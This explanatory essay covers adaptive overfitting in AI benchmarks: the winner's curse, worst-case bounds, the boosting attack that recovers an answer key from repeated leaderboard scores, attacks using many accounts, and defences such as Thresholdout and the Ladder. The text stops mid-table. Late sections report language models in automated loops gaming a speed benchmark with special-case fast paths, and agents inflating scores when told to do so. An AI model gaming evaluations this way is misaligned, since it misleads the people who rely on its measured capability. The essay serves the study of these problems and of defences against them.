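# How repeated developer adjustment between evaluation rounds inflates measured AI capability

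## How a score comes to depend on the test that produced it

Developers measure AI systems with fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually called benchmarks or evaluations, that have a rule for marking each answer. The score is mainly useful as an estimate of how the system would do on new questions of the same kind. This estimate is sound if the developer built the system without using the test. In practice, developers look at the score, change something and run the same test again, sometimes dozens of times. The score can then rise faster than the system's ability, and the excess is called adaptive overfitting. It can happen without cheating, even when the developer has never read the test questions.

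### Three rounds on a hidden test

Suppose a company keeps 500 questions on its own server. An outside developer uploads a system and gets back only the percentage of correct answers, which is 70.0% in the first round. The developer rewrites the instructions that the system receives before each question, and the score rises to 71.6%, so the developer keeps the new instructions. For the third round, the developer adds a step in which the system checks its own answers. The score falls to 70.8%, so the developer removes that step and announces an accuracy of 71.6%.

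The first score was a fair measurement. The developer knew nothing about the 500 questions, so luck was as likely to push the result down as up. Later scores stopped being independent of the questions once the developer used them to compare versions. The developer kept the new instructions because of a net difference of eight questions and dropped the checking step because of a net difference of four. With a different 500 questions, the developer might have kept the checking step. The final system therefore depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test, and the announced score comes from those same questions.

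Hardt (2015) also argues, in *The reusable holdout*, that once a team modifies its model because of a score on held-back data, the model depends on those data, even though the team has never seen them. Some developers concede this about their own work. *Zuse* (2026), a technical report on a decision model for European languages, reports that its developers scored five versions of a model on English test questions and recorded the results alongside decisions about their flagship, so "independence from selection cannot be claimed".

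### The population score and the gap

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. The population score is the average the system would get over the whole super-population. The gap, which is the reported score minus the population score, measures how wrong the reported score is.

If the test had no influence on a system's development, the gap between the system's score and its true accuracy is only sampling error, which averages out to zero. The typical size of the gap is the standard error, which for right-or-wrong marking is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues point out in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* that this reasoning assumes the model does not depend on the test set, and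 that developers undermine this assumption when they choose models or settings based on test results.

Adaptive overfitting is the part of a score's inflation that exists because earlier results on the same test guided development. It can't be measured from one score, because ordinary luck also affects any single score. The natural way to estimate it is to test the model on new questions from the same source that haven't influenced any decision.

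### Five reasons why a score rises

A higher score in a later round can have several causes, often at once. These causes differ in how much of the gain would remain on a fresh test.

| Why the score rose | Example | What happens to the gain on a fresh test | Adaptive overfitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | The system learns a better way to break problems into steps | It remains | No |
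| Choice of a lucky candidate | The developer tries many versions and keeps the top scorer | The lucky part disappears | Yes |
| Feedback about particular questions | The developer reads the failures and patches them | It remains only where a patch also helps with similar questions | Yes, for the part that disappears |
| Training for the format or topic | The model practises on thousands of questions in the style of the test | It remains | No |
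| Contamination | The training data contained the test questions and their answers | Most of it disappears | No |

Feedback about particular questions is the hardest to classify, because a failed question often points to a real weakness. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied systems in which a language model reads its current instructions and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instructions. Adding "show the units in every answer" may help on all questions, while clearing up an ambiguity found in only one question helps only on that question.

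Training for the format raises the population score as well as the test score, since the population consists of questions of that kind, so a fresh test in the same format would not reveal a problem. The score can still mislead anyone who takes it as a sign of broader ability. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares a model trained this way to a weaker student who has crammed harder for the exam, and suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

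Contamination pushes the reported score above the population score, but it doesn't require feedback from earlier results, so it can inflate even a model's first score. Earlier results cause contamination only if a developer sees which questions the system failed and adds them to the training data.

A fresh test has its own weakness, which is that the new questions may be harder. Researchers call such a difference distribution shift, and it can look exactly like adaptive overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the first and 11 to 14 on the second. They split each drop into three parts:

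old score − new score = adaptive overfitting + difference in difficulty + sampling error

Sampling error was small, at most about a point either way for the 10,000 new ImageNet pictures. For a single model, though, the other two parts only ever appear as a sum. If a system falls from 74% to 70%, the missing four points could be all overfitting, all difficulty or any mixture. (Easier new questions would do the reverse and hide real overfitting.)

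Comparing systems can help show whether a lower score on a new test comes from harder questions or adaptive overfitting. Harder questions lower every system's score, even when the developer never saw a score, while adaptive overfitting should cause the largest drops in the most heavily tuned systems. Recht and colleagues found that later models, whose developers had more opportunity to adapt them to the old tests, tended to lose less than earlier ones. They concluded that the drops came mainly from slightly harder images.

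### Twenty variants and a lucky winner

The simplest form of adaptive overfitting is choosing the variant that scored highest by luck, and the size of the effect can be calculated by hand. Suppose a developer has twenty variants of a system, each with different wording in its instructions, and the wording makes no difference, so every variant has a population score of exactly 70%. The developer runs each one once on a 500-question test.

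The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points, so most of the scores fall between 68% and 72%. However, the developer will report the highest score. The highest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which here is about 3.8 points (1.87 × 2.05). The developer would therefore report about 73.8%, and the same candidate would drop back to about 70% on a fresh test. This upward bias in the best-scoring candidate's result is called the winner's curse.

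The developer is no worse off for picking the highest-scoring variant, because all twenty are equally good, but that variant's score is too high. Much of the bias appears after only a few variants. The best of two already scores 1.2 points too high on average, the best of five 2.4 and the best of ten 3.2. A longer test reduces the bias, but halving it takes four times as many questions.

If the variants differ in true ability, part of the winner's lead is real. In Hu and Tang's model the real share is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the spread of true ability among the variants and e is the part of the measurement error specific to each one. If true ability in the example also varied by 2.05 points, the winner would lead the average variant by about 5.4 points. Half of that lead would come from ability and half from luck, so the inflation would fall to 2.7 points.

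The figure of 3.8 points also assumes independent errors, which is unrealistic because all twenty variants are tested on the same 500 questions. If the draw includes too many easy questions, every score rises, which gives no variant an advantage. A lemma in *The graph alignment problem* (2024), a work of mathematics, gives the derivation in one line. Each error is the sum of a common term and an individual term. The common term is the same for every variant, so it comes out of the maximum and averages zero. Only the individual terms affect which variant wins, and if every pair of variants' errors has correlation ρ, the winner's bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

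*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent mistakes would have produced 62%. Disagreement was about 0.4 times what independence predicts, which implies a correlation ρ of roughly 0.6. Among twenty models from one automated search over network designs, pairwise agreement was 97.5%. These models were about 96.8% accurate, and independent models that accurate would agree on about 94% of images, so the implied correlation is again roughly 0.6. At that correlation, the best of the twenty variants would score about 72.4% instead of 73.8%.

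Language models seem to show a similar pattern. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on many tests the variance of the difference between two models' scores is close to the variance of one model's score. That implies a correlation of about one half, and a winning score of about 72.7%. Wang also separates two kinds of luck. One comes from the draw of questions, and similar models largely share it. The other arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Models do not share this second kind, so the top scorer among twenty nearly identical variants will still be partly lucky. Running each variant several times and averaging the results removes much of it.

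The estimated bias is smaller still on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known leaderboard based on 500 software-engineering tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 173 entries and estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. In a simulation with the same spread of abilities and shared task difficulty, the winner's score was on average 1.41 points too high. The bias is small partly because most of the entries were too far behind to win by luck. These figures cover only the luck involved in topping a ranking, which exists even if no entrant ever sees a score. Any adaptation by the entrants, including choosing among private variants that never appeared on the leaderboard, would add to the bias.

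Choosing once among twenty variants is also a mild case. Hu and Tang let systems rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds and keep whatever scored better on the same few questions. With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points above accuracy on held-out questions; with 256, they were 1 to 5 points above. The excess did not simply add up from round to round, because a version that had scored well by luck was harder for later versions to beat. Changes accepted later overstated their gains by less than would be expected with a fresh set of questions. A developer who deliberately combines the feedback from many submissions can inflate a score much more than this, and formal worst-case bounds describe that case.

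### Score, ranking and threshold

How much this matters depends on how people use the score. Some need its absolute value, for instance to estimate how often a system will fail in use. Others rank systems to choose between them, or check whether a system meets a threshold, such as a minimum accuracy for release.

Suppose three systems have population scores of 80%, 75% and 70%, and repeated testing inflates each by three points. All three measured scores are too high, but the ranking is still correct. With a pass mark of 72%, the weakest system passes when it should have failed, while the other two verdicts remain correct. If instead only the weakest system's developer tuned against the test, and its score rose by six points, that system would move up to second place and the ranking would also be wrong.

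Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested whether such tuning changes how models rank. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight designs on each of five image and language tasks, with 30 repetitions and 30 random choices of training settings per repetition. When they picked every design's settings by its test score, all the scores rose by similar amounts and only 2 of the 40 designs changed rank, through swaps between models too close to tell apart. When they tuned one design on the test but not its rivals, 18 of the 40 moved up. Their search was random, so no result guided the next attempt. A developer who learns from each round could inflate scores more and less evenly.

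Even when the bias is uniform, comparisons among the leaders are unreliable if their scores are nearly equal. Xu and colleagues could not distinguish the top 13 entries on SWE-bench Verified from one another. They judged the current leaders' score to be inflated by 0.9 points. The record on that leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

When a test has a pass mark, whether inflation changes the result depends on how far the system is from that mark. Three points of inflation turn a fail into a pass for a system just below the mark, but make no difference to one that clears it by fifteen. If the pass mark is 73%, each of the earlier variants, with a true accuracy of 70%, has about an 8% chance of passing on a single attempt. With twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%.

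The rule "keep the change if the score goes up" also sets a threshold, at zero. Hu and Tang work through the case of a change that makes a system worse by one standard error. About one time in six, the score goes up anyway, so the developer records a gain and keeps the worse system. In those cases, the measured effect is on average about 1.5 standard errors too favourable, or roughly three points on the 500-question test.

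## Theory: how large the inflation can be in the worst case

A worst-case bound gives the largest inflation a developer could produce by any method with a given number of submissions. If the developer fixes every system before seeing any scores, the bound is small and barely grows with the number of systems. It is much larger if the developer uses earlier scores to choose the next submission, and a simple attack achieves much of that inflation with a system that has no ability.

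### Systems fixed in advance

Take a single system, built without any use of the test. Each of the n questions is a random draw and each mark is 0 or 1, so the score is an average of n independent marks. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that such an average lands more than ε away from its expected value:

P(|score − population score| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n)

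Now suppose there are k systems. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which statisticians call the union bound. So the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / (2n))

The number of systems, k, appears only inside a logarithm, so the error on a test of n questions is of order √(log k / n). With 4,000 questions, one system's score is within 2.1 points of its population score with 95% confidence. The margin is 3.5 points for 400 systems at once and 4.7 for a million. The union bound holds however similar or different the systems are.

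### The step that fails

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write the developer's choice as a formula. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the systems and R₁, R₂ and so on are their reported scores, then

f_t = A(f₁, R₁, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1})

where A is whatever method the developer uses to get from past results to the next system. Through the reported scores, system t depends on the draw of questions, but Hoeffding's inequality needs a system that was settled before the draw. The marks of system t no longer behave like n independent draws centred on its population score. The union bound still holds, but the term 2·exp(−2ε²n) that it adds up for system t is no longer valid.

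The argument can be repaired, but it then gives a weaker bound. A test of n questions has n + 1 possible scores, so k exact scores can form at most (n + 1)^k different histories. For a given method A, each history leads to one next system, so someone could in principle list all of these systems before drawing the questions. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to every system on the list. The logarithm of the list's maximum length is k·ln(n + 1), so the bound on the error is now of order √(k·log n / n), with k outside the logarithm.

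For 400 submissions on 4,000 questions, the repaired guarantee limits inflation only to 64 points, which is too loose to be useful. The true worst case could be anywhere between 3.5 and 64 points, and finding out how large it is requires an actual attack.

### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt's attack works on a test where every question has two possible answers. It has four steps:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
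2. Note the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that scored above 50% and discard the rest.
4. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept lists gave, and submit the result.

Suppose coin flips decided the correct answers to the test's 4,000 questions, so every possible system has a population score of 50%. The attacker submits 400 random lists of answers and keeps the roughly 200 that score above 50%. The scores have a standard error of √(0.25/4000), or 0.79 percentage points. The upper half of a bell curve averages about 0.80 standard errors (√(2/π)) above the centre, so the kept lists average about 50.63%.

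That edge is tiny, but all 200 lists have it. On any one question, an average of about 101.26 of the 200 votes will be right, compared with 100 by pure chance. The number of right votes has a standard deviation of √200/2, or 7.07, so the average lead is 0.18 standard deviations. A bell curve centred 0.18 standard deviations above the halfway mark has 57.1% of its area above that mark, so the majority is right on about 57.1% of the questions. The leaderboard therefore shows 57.1% for a system that would score 50% on a fresh test.

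The same steps give a general formula. If the attacker keeps r lists, each has an edge of 1/√(2πn). The expected lead in the vote is r times that edge, while the noise in the vote is only √r/2, so the lead is √(2r/(πn)) standard deviations. Near its centre the bell curve has a height of 1/√(2π), and multiplying the two gives

bias ≈ √(r/n) / π

With r = 200 and n = 4,000, this comes to 0.224/3.14, or 7.1 points. Since r is about half of k, the bias grows as √(k/n). The square root arises because adding votes increases the lead in proportion to r but the noise only in proportion to √r.

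Combining the lists does much better than choosing the luckiest one. The figures below are percentage points above the true 50%, on 4,000 questions.

| Random lists submitted | 95% guarantee for systems fixed in advance | Luckiest single list, on average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| 1,600 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 13.9 |

The attacker could have written all 400 random lists before the first score came back, so the guarantee of 3.5 points covers them. Only the 401st submission, the majority vote, uses the scores, and it exceeds the limit. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) also notes that a single round of adaptivity is enough to make plain averages unreliable.

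Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the leaderboard score, and averaged five runs. The attacker submitted answers to all 12,000 and did not need to know which ones counted. The leaderboard score grew more inflated with more submissions, while the final list of answers stayed close to 50% accuracy on the other 8,000 labels. Blum and Hardt also proved that the attack does not need exact scores. With n scored questions, scores accurate to within 1/√n are enough for k submissions to produce a bias of order √(k/n). For 4,000 questions, 1/√n is about 1.6 percentage points, so rounding scores to the nearest whole per cent would not stop the attack.

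The attack also wastes the lists that scored below 50%. Reversing every answer in such a list brings its score above 50%, so all 400 lists could be used in the vote, which raises the displayed score to about 60%. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, also give more weight to lists whose scores were further from chance, which would bring the score in the example to about 62%. They cite a 1963 result of Erdős and Rényi, which implies that on the order of n/log n exact scores are enough to work out the entire answer key of a two-answer test.

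### Limits on any scoring method

All of this assumes that the organiser reports the plain percentage of correct answers. An organiser might be able to process the same data differently and return figures that stay close to the population score whatever the developer does.

Theorists study this with statistical queries. A statistical query is a request for the fraction of a population that has some yes-or-no property, such as "this system answers correctly". The organiser holds n random samples and must answer every query to within a small fixed error. If the analyst fixes all the queries in advance, plain averages over the samples can accurately answer a number of queries that is exponential in n. If the queries are adaptive, meaning that the analyst chooses each one after seeing earlier answers, plain averages can fail after a number of queries proportional to n. Dwork and colleagues showed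 that adding a little random noise to each answer raises the number of adaptive queries that can be answered accurately to roughly n². They also gave a method that can answer exponentially many adaptive queries, but its running time is exponential in the number of attributes that describe each sample.

Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no computationally efficient method can stay accurate on about n³ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered this limit to order n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, which nearly matches what the noise method achieves. So an organiser using a computationally efficient method can't do much better than adding noise, at least against the worst possible analyst.

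Both proofs construct such an analyst, who knows the whole population but not which samples the organiser holds, and tries to identify those samples from the answers. The queries come from fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers devised to trace pirated copies of films back to the original buyers. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the analyst uses roughly n² queries to expose one sample and repeats this about n times, for a total of about n³. Steinke and Ullman use a code that adapts as it goes and needs only about n² queries in total. Once the analyst has identified nearly all the samples, they can easily find a query that the organiser will answer badly.

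The theorems assume that each data point has enough attributes, relative to n, that the sample cannot come close to covering all the possibilities. They also assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptography relies on the same assumption, which nobody has proved. The proofs use one-way functions to encrypt the queries, so that the organiser cannot learn anything about the population from the way a query is written. If the number of attributes is very large (of order n² in Steinke and Ullman's version), the result holds without any cryptographic assumption, even for an organiser with unlimited computing power.

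These results are less serious for leaderboards than they sound. They assume a developer who knows the full population of questions and answers, and no benchmark developer does. The theorems also require an accurate answer to every query, while a leaderboard mainly needs an accurate value for the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism avoids the limit by guaranteeing only the accuracy of that score.

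### More answer options

The attack so far depends on each question having two answers. Many tests have more, and Feldman and colleagues proved that this makes inflation harder. For a test with m equally plausible answers per question, they showed that no attacker can achieve a bias larger than about

max{ √(k/(nm)), k/n }

up to logarithmic factors. The proof is the counting argument from earlier, with one change. A fixed list of guesses now has an expected score of 1/m, and a score far above that is rarer than it would be with two answers. The first term is the larger one as long as k is below roughly n/m. In that range, going from two options to four means the attacker needs at least about twice as many submissions to guarantee breaking the same limit.

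The best practical attack that Feldman and colleagues found achieves a bias of order √(k/n)/m, which is less than this bound allows. They conjecture that no attack treating each question separately can do better. In their simulations on 100,000 questions, the number of submissions needed for a given bias grew slightly faster than the number of options.

This protection shrinks when the attacker already has a decent model. Feldman and colleagues tried their attack on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test pictures and 1,000 categories, starting with a model that was right 75.1% of the time. When the attack used the model's confidence in each category as a starting point, 5,200 submissions raised accuracy by only 0.42 points. The gain rose to 1.44 points when they attacked only the 10,000 pictures on which the model was least confident. It reached 3.0 points when they also limited the choice for each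 picture to the model's top two guesses instead of all 1,000 categories.

A good starting system also limits how much an attacker can gain. Suppose that in the earlier example the system already answers 3,000 of the 4,000 questions correctly and can only guess between two answers on each of the other 1,000. If the attacker knows which 1,000 these are, 400 submissions and a majority vote raise accuracy on them by about 14 points. That is 3.5 points across the whole test, half of what the same effort gained when starting from pure guessing.

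An attacker can inflate scores even on tests with free-form answers, where the number of possible answers is unlimited, by reducing each question to a choice between the answers of two existing models. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, did this on four current language-model benchmarks. They submitted random assignments of questions to models and combined the successful ones by majority vote, which produced gaps of several points between scores on the reused test and scores on held-out questions.

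### Ordinary developers

These bounds describe the most inflation someone could produce by trying, so they can't be used to determine how much of a particular score is inflation. The boosting attacker aims only to inflate the score, submitting random answers and using the scores only to recover the answer key. A developer who rewrites a prompt and keeps the change if the score rises might use only a small fraction of the (n + 1)^k possible histories, and there is usually no way to know how small. The bounds also leave out constants, and k is rarely public, so nobody can correct a published score by subtracting √(k/n).

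Feldman and colleagues think that attacks on tests with many categories are sophisticated enough that a well-intentioned practitioner is unlikely to carry one out by accident. That seems right for the ImageNet attack, but it is less convincing for simpler cases, because Dwork and colleagues describe an ordinary-looking analysis with the same flaw. An analyst has n records with d measurements each, all pure noise. The analyst checks whether each measurement leans positive or negative in the data, flips the sign of those that lean negative, and adds them all up. The true average of the combined measure is zero, but on the same data it comes out at √(2/π)·√(d/n) standard deviations on average. With 400 measurements and 4,000 records, that is a quarter of a standard deviation. Combining many weak signals is normal practice, and the only mistake is judging the result on the same data used to choose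 the signs.

Automated development may also come to exploit a test without anyone asking for it. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models write faster programs for graphics chips, without telling them to game the measurement. A loop kept each new version whose measured speed improved. Of 53 programs that beat their starting point, 16 did not keep the gain on a configuration that the loop had never measured. One ran eight times faster than the original on the measured configurations but 10% slower on the new one, because the model had written a special fast path for the benchmark case. However, the new configurations had different sizes or parameters from the measured ones, so the 30% failure rate mixes adaptive overfitting with distribution shift. Gallego also attributes two of the 16 failures to hardware limits.

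*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found almost no inflation in more conventional model development. The researchers let AI agents develop models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds each, with a score after every round, and the scores stayed close to those on held-out data throughout. Their explanation builds on the counting argument. If a short description is enough to rebuild the winning system, then only a limited number of systems could have won, and the union bound becomes useful again. To test this, they gave a new agent a description of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and no access to the scores. The new agent's system matched the original to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints. When they instead gave agents the scoring data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means, the score exceeded the held-out result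 by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints, and short descriptions could not reproduce those gains.

The idea is plausible but doesn't explain the size of the effect. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token description still allows an error of about 20 points on 5,000 questions, far more than the gaps Bertran and colleagues observed. They acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely.

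## Theory: releasing less feedback, and what changes with several criteria

The boosting attack works because the organiser returns a nearly exact score for every submission. Developers can only adapt to what they learn, so an organiser who releases less can reuse the same test more often. The reusable holdout reveals a hidden score only when it contradicts a result that the developer already has, and the Ladder reveals one only when it clearly beats the best so far. Both have proofs that hold for any developer. But the Ladder protects less well when people compare systems on several criteria, as is now common for language models.

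### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, consider a developer who can study a training set freely, while an organiser keeps a hidden holdout set from the same population. The developer wants to know whether a result on the training set, such as a model's accuracy, also holds in the population. Normally the organiser would report the model's accuracy on the holdout set. Under their algorithm, Thresholdout, the organiser does so only when the training result is misleading:

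1. Compute the average result on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, return the training average.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout average plus a small random amount, and deduct one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of the training set and the threshold is one percentage point. If its holdout accuracy is 79.5%, the developer gets back 80%, which they already knew. If its holdout accuracy is 74%, they get back roughly 74% and the budget falls by one. The budget limits how many corrections the developer can receive, and checks that confirm the training result don't reduce it. The organiser also adds noise to the threshold so that the developer can't work out the exact holdout accuracy by finding where the answer changes.

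The noise makes the answers differentially private, a term from research on protecting personal data. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. In a holdout set of n records, one record can move an average by at most 1/n, so a little noise hides its effect. Anything the developer builds from such answers is equally insensitive to single records, whatever method they use. A system can't overfit much to a set of records if no single record has much influence on it. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, shows that if a developer chooses a system through an ε-differentially private algorithm, the chance that its holdout average is more than ε from its population average is at most 6·exp(−ε²n). This bound is only slightly weaker than Hoeffding's inequality for a system fixed in advance.

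The holdout size that Thresholdout needs grows with the logarithm of the number of checks and roughly with the square root of the budget. With a holdout of size n, the developer can therefore make exponentially many checks in n, as long as the number of corrections stays below about n². The theorem's constants are very large, though. Keeping 400 checks accurate to within five points with 95% confidence requires about 6.4 million holdout records, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and they chose looser ones for their experiment.

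In that experiment, the training and holdout sets each had 10,000 records with 10,000 attributes. The labels were coin flips, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough on both sets and had the same sign. The classifier then predicted each label by a vote of the 500 attributes with the strongest correlations. With an ordinary holdout, it scored above 63% on both sets but no better than chance on fresh data, because the analyst had used both sets to choose the attributes.

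The analyst then repeated the procedure through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04. Each correlation had a standard deviation of 0.01, so the training and holdout values rarely differed by as much as 0.04, and the analyst usually got back the training value. The analyst therefore learned little about the holdout set, and the final classifier did not overfit to it. The reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to four points, since Thresholdout returns the training accuracy whenever it is that close to the holdout accuracy. In another version of the experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, enough for the best possible classifier to be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

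Thresholdout is hard to apply to most AI benchmarks because it compares a model's score on hidden questions with its score on similar training questions. Language models are trained mostly on ordinary text, so there is usually no such training score. An organiser could create one by publishing half of the questions for practice and keeping the other half hidden.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, and it needs only the test itself. The organiser picks a margin η, such as two percentage points, and then does the following for each submission:

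1. Compute the submission's score on the hidden test.
2. If the score beats the displayed best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it as the new best.
3. Otherwise leave the display unchanged and tell the developer nothing else.

The developer at the start of the report tested three versions on 500 hidden questions, and they scored 70.0%, 71.6% and 70.8%. A Ladder with a two-point margin would have displayed 70% all three times. The developer would have had no evidence that the new instructions helped and could not have announced a score of 71.6%.

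Blum and Hardt judge the Ladder only by how close the displayed score stays to the population score of the best system so far. They define the leaderboard error as the largest gap between these two scores at any point in the competition.

The proof repairs the union bound by counting histories, as in the argument for exact scores, but there are now far fewer histories to count. Every change raises the display by at least η, and scores can't exceed 100%, so the display can change only about 1/η times. To reconstruct everything the developer has seen, it is enough to list the rounds in which the display changed and the new value each time. For k submissions this list takes at most

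(1/η + 2)·log₂(4k/η)

bits. With 400 submissions and a margin of seven points, that is about 236 bits. A history of 400 exact scores on 4,000 questions takes about 4,790 bits.

A history of b bits allows at most 2^b possible systems, so for 400 submissions on 4,000 questions the guaranteed bound on the error is about 21 points, compared with 64 for exact scores. It rises to only 26 points for a million submissions, with a slightly larger margin. These bounds are still far too loose to correct a published score, but they barely depend on how often developers submit.

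Choosing η involves a trade-off. A small margin lets the display change more often, which increases the number of histories, while a large margin makes the display coarse. The part of the error that comes from counting histories is of order √(log(kn)/(ηn)). Setting this equal to η gives η³ = log(kn)/n, so the best achievable leaderboard error under this proof is of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The error bound again depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, as it does for systems fixed in advance. But it has a cube root in place of a square root, so it shrinks more slowly as the test grows. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below order √(log k / n), even when developers fix all their systems before seeing any scores.

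*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed this gap by adding random noise to both the comparison and the displayed score. The error of this version, Shaky Ladder, shrinks as n^(−2/5), ignoring logarithms. Hardt also proved that no algorithm can improve on n^(−1/3) if its displayed scores always stay close to the actual test scores, as they do in the original Ladder. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the error to one percentage point takes about 10,000 questions for systems fixed in advance, 100,000 with Shaky Ladder and a million with the original. Improving on Shaky Ladder would be difficult, because any better leaderboard method would also improve the best known ways of answering arbitrary adaptive queries.

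An organiser may not know what margin suits a competition, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets its own. It compares the new submission with the current best on each question and uses the standard error of the difference as the margin. Two similar systems disagree on few questions, so the margin between them is small. Blum and Hardt tested this version against the boosting attack on 4,000 labels, and the displayed score differed from the true score by about as much as chance alone would produce. Each record makes the next one less likely, so k random submissions set only about log k records, which leaves the attacker with few answer lists to combine.

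Zheng (2015) points out in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* that a different attack does break the self-setting version. The attacker submits a list of answers that is half 1s and half 0s, then swaps a 1 and a 0 in each new submission. If both new answers are right, a score on 1,000 questions rises by 0.2 points. The two lists differ on only two questions, so the margin is 0.14 points and the displayed score changes. The attacker keeps the swap and tries another. A fixed margin of one point would hide these small gains.

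### Replaying a real competition

Holding back scores could make a leaderboard less useful to honest developers, so Blum and Hardt checked how much the Ladder would change a real ranking. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, gave them the submissions to its Photo Quality Prediction contest. About 200 teams had made 1,830 submissions, and the researchers could process 1,785 of them. Kaggle had used 3,600 of the 12,000 test photos for the public leaderboard and the other 8,400 for the private leaderboard, which decided the final ranking.

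Blum and Hardt ran every submission through the self-setting Ladder and recomputed both leaderboards. Among the top ten on the private leaderboard, only sixth and eighth place changed, and on the public leaderboard, only fifth, sixth and seventh did. The differences between such close competitors were too small to matter. When Blum and Hardt used the private photos to compare the top public submission with the nine below it, only the eighth- and ninth-place submissions differed significantly from it after a correction for multiple comparisons.

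This replay is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking. It is much weaker evidence on whether the Ladder prevents inflation, because this contest had almost none. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public photos than on the private ones, a difference that chance could explain. The teams had also chosen their submissions after seeing Kaggle's precise scores. Under a real Ladder they would have learned less and might have submitted different systems, and a replay can't show whether those would have been better or worse.

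Blum and Hardt also use the Ladder to explain why reused tests sometimes hold up well in practice. Researchers who change course only when a new system clearly beats the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. Hardt extends the concern about reusing tests to companies that repeatedly use an internal benchmark to test changes before release. These companies could follow the same rule.

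### One developer with many accounts

The Ladder's guarantee depends on the organiser knowing who is submitting. In the simplest version, the organiser runs one Ladder for each team and displays that team's best score. A team that opens several accounts sees a separate best score for each and can combine what it learns from them.

Zheng extended the proof to a developer with M accounts and found an error bound of order (M·log k / n)^(1/3). The bound grows with the cube root of M, so ten accounts roughly double it. If the developer opens a new account for every submission, each submission is the first on its account, so the organiser always displays its score. The Ladder is then no better than an ordinary leaderboard, apart from the rounding. In Zheng's simulation on 1,000 questions, a boosting attack with 1,000 accounts raised the displayed score from 50% to about 80%.

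Showing only exact ranks is no protection either. Zheng describes a developer with two accounts who changes one answer at a time. Whenever the change lets one account overtake the other, the developer knows the new answer is right. By repeating this, the developer eventually gets a perfect score.

Organisers can ban extra accounts, as most competitions do. Blum and Hardt also suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of each team, and comparing every new submission with each place from the top down, so organisers don't need to know who submitted what. Zheng doubts that the Ladder is worth using in most competitions, since a million test questions might be more useful to participants as training data. However, that figure comes from an upper bound, and Zheng knows of no attack that does as much damage as the bound allows.

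### Many ways to be best

The Ladder works because, with a single score, the best result can rise by a clear margin only a few times. But many current benchmarks cover several tasks, and users weight them differently. One user may care only about coding, another about the average over all tasks. Allouah and Duchi show that a system can then set a record under one weighting while being mediocre under others, which means many more submissions can be the best under some weighting.

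Their smallest example has two criteria and three systems. The figures below are error rates, so lower is better, and the criteria names are only illustrative.

| System, in order of submission | Errors in maths | Errors in coding | Average of the two | Coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

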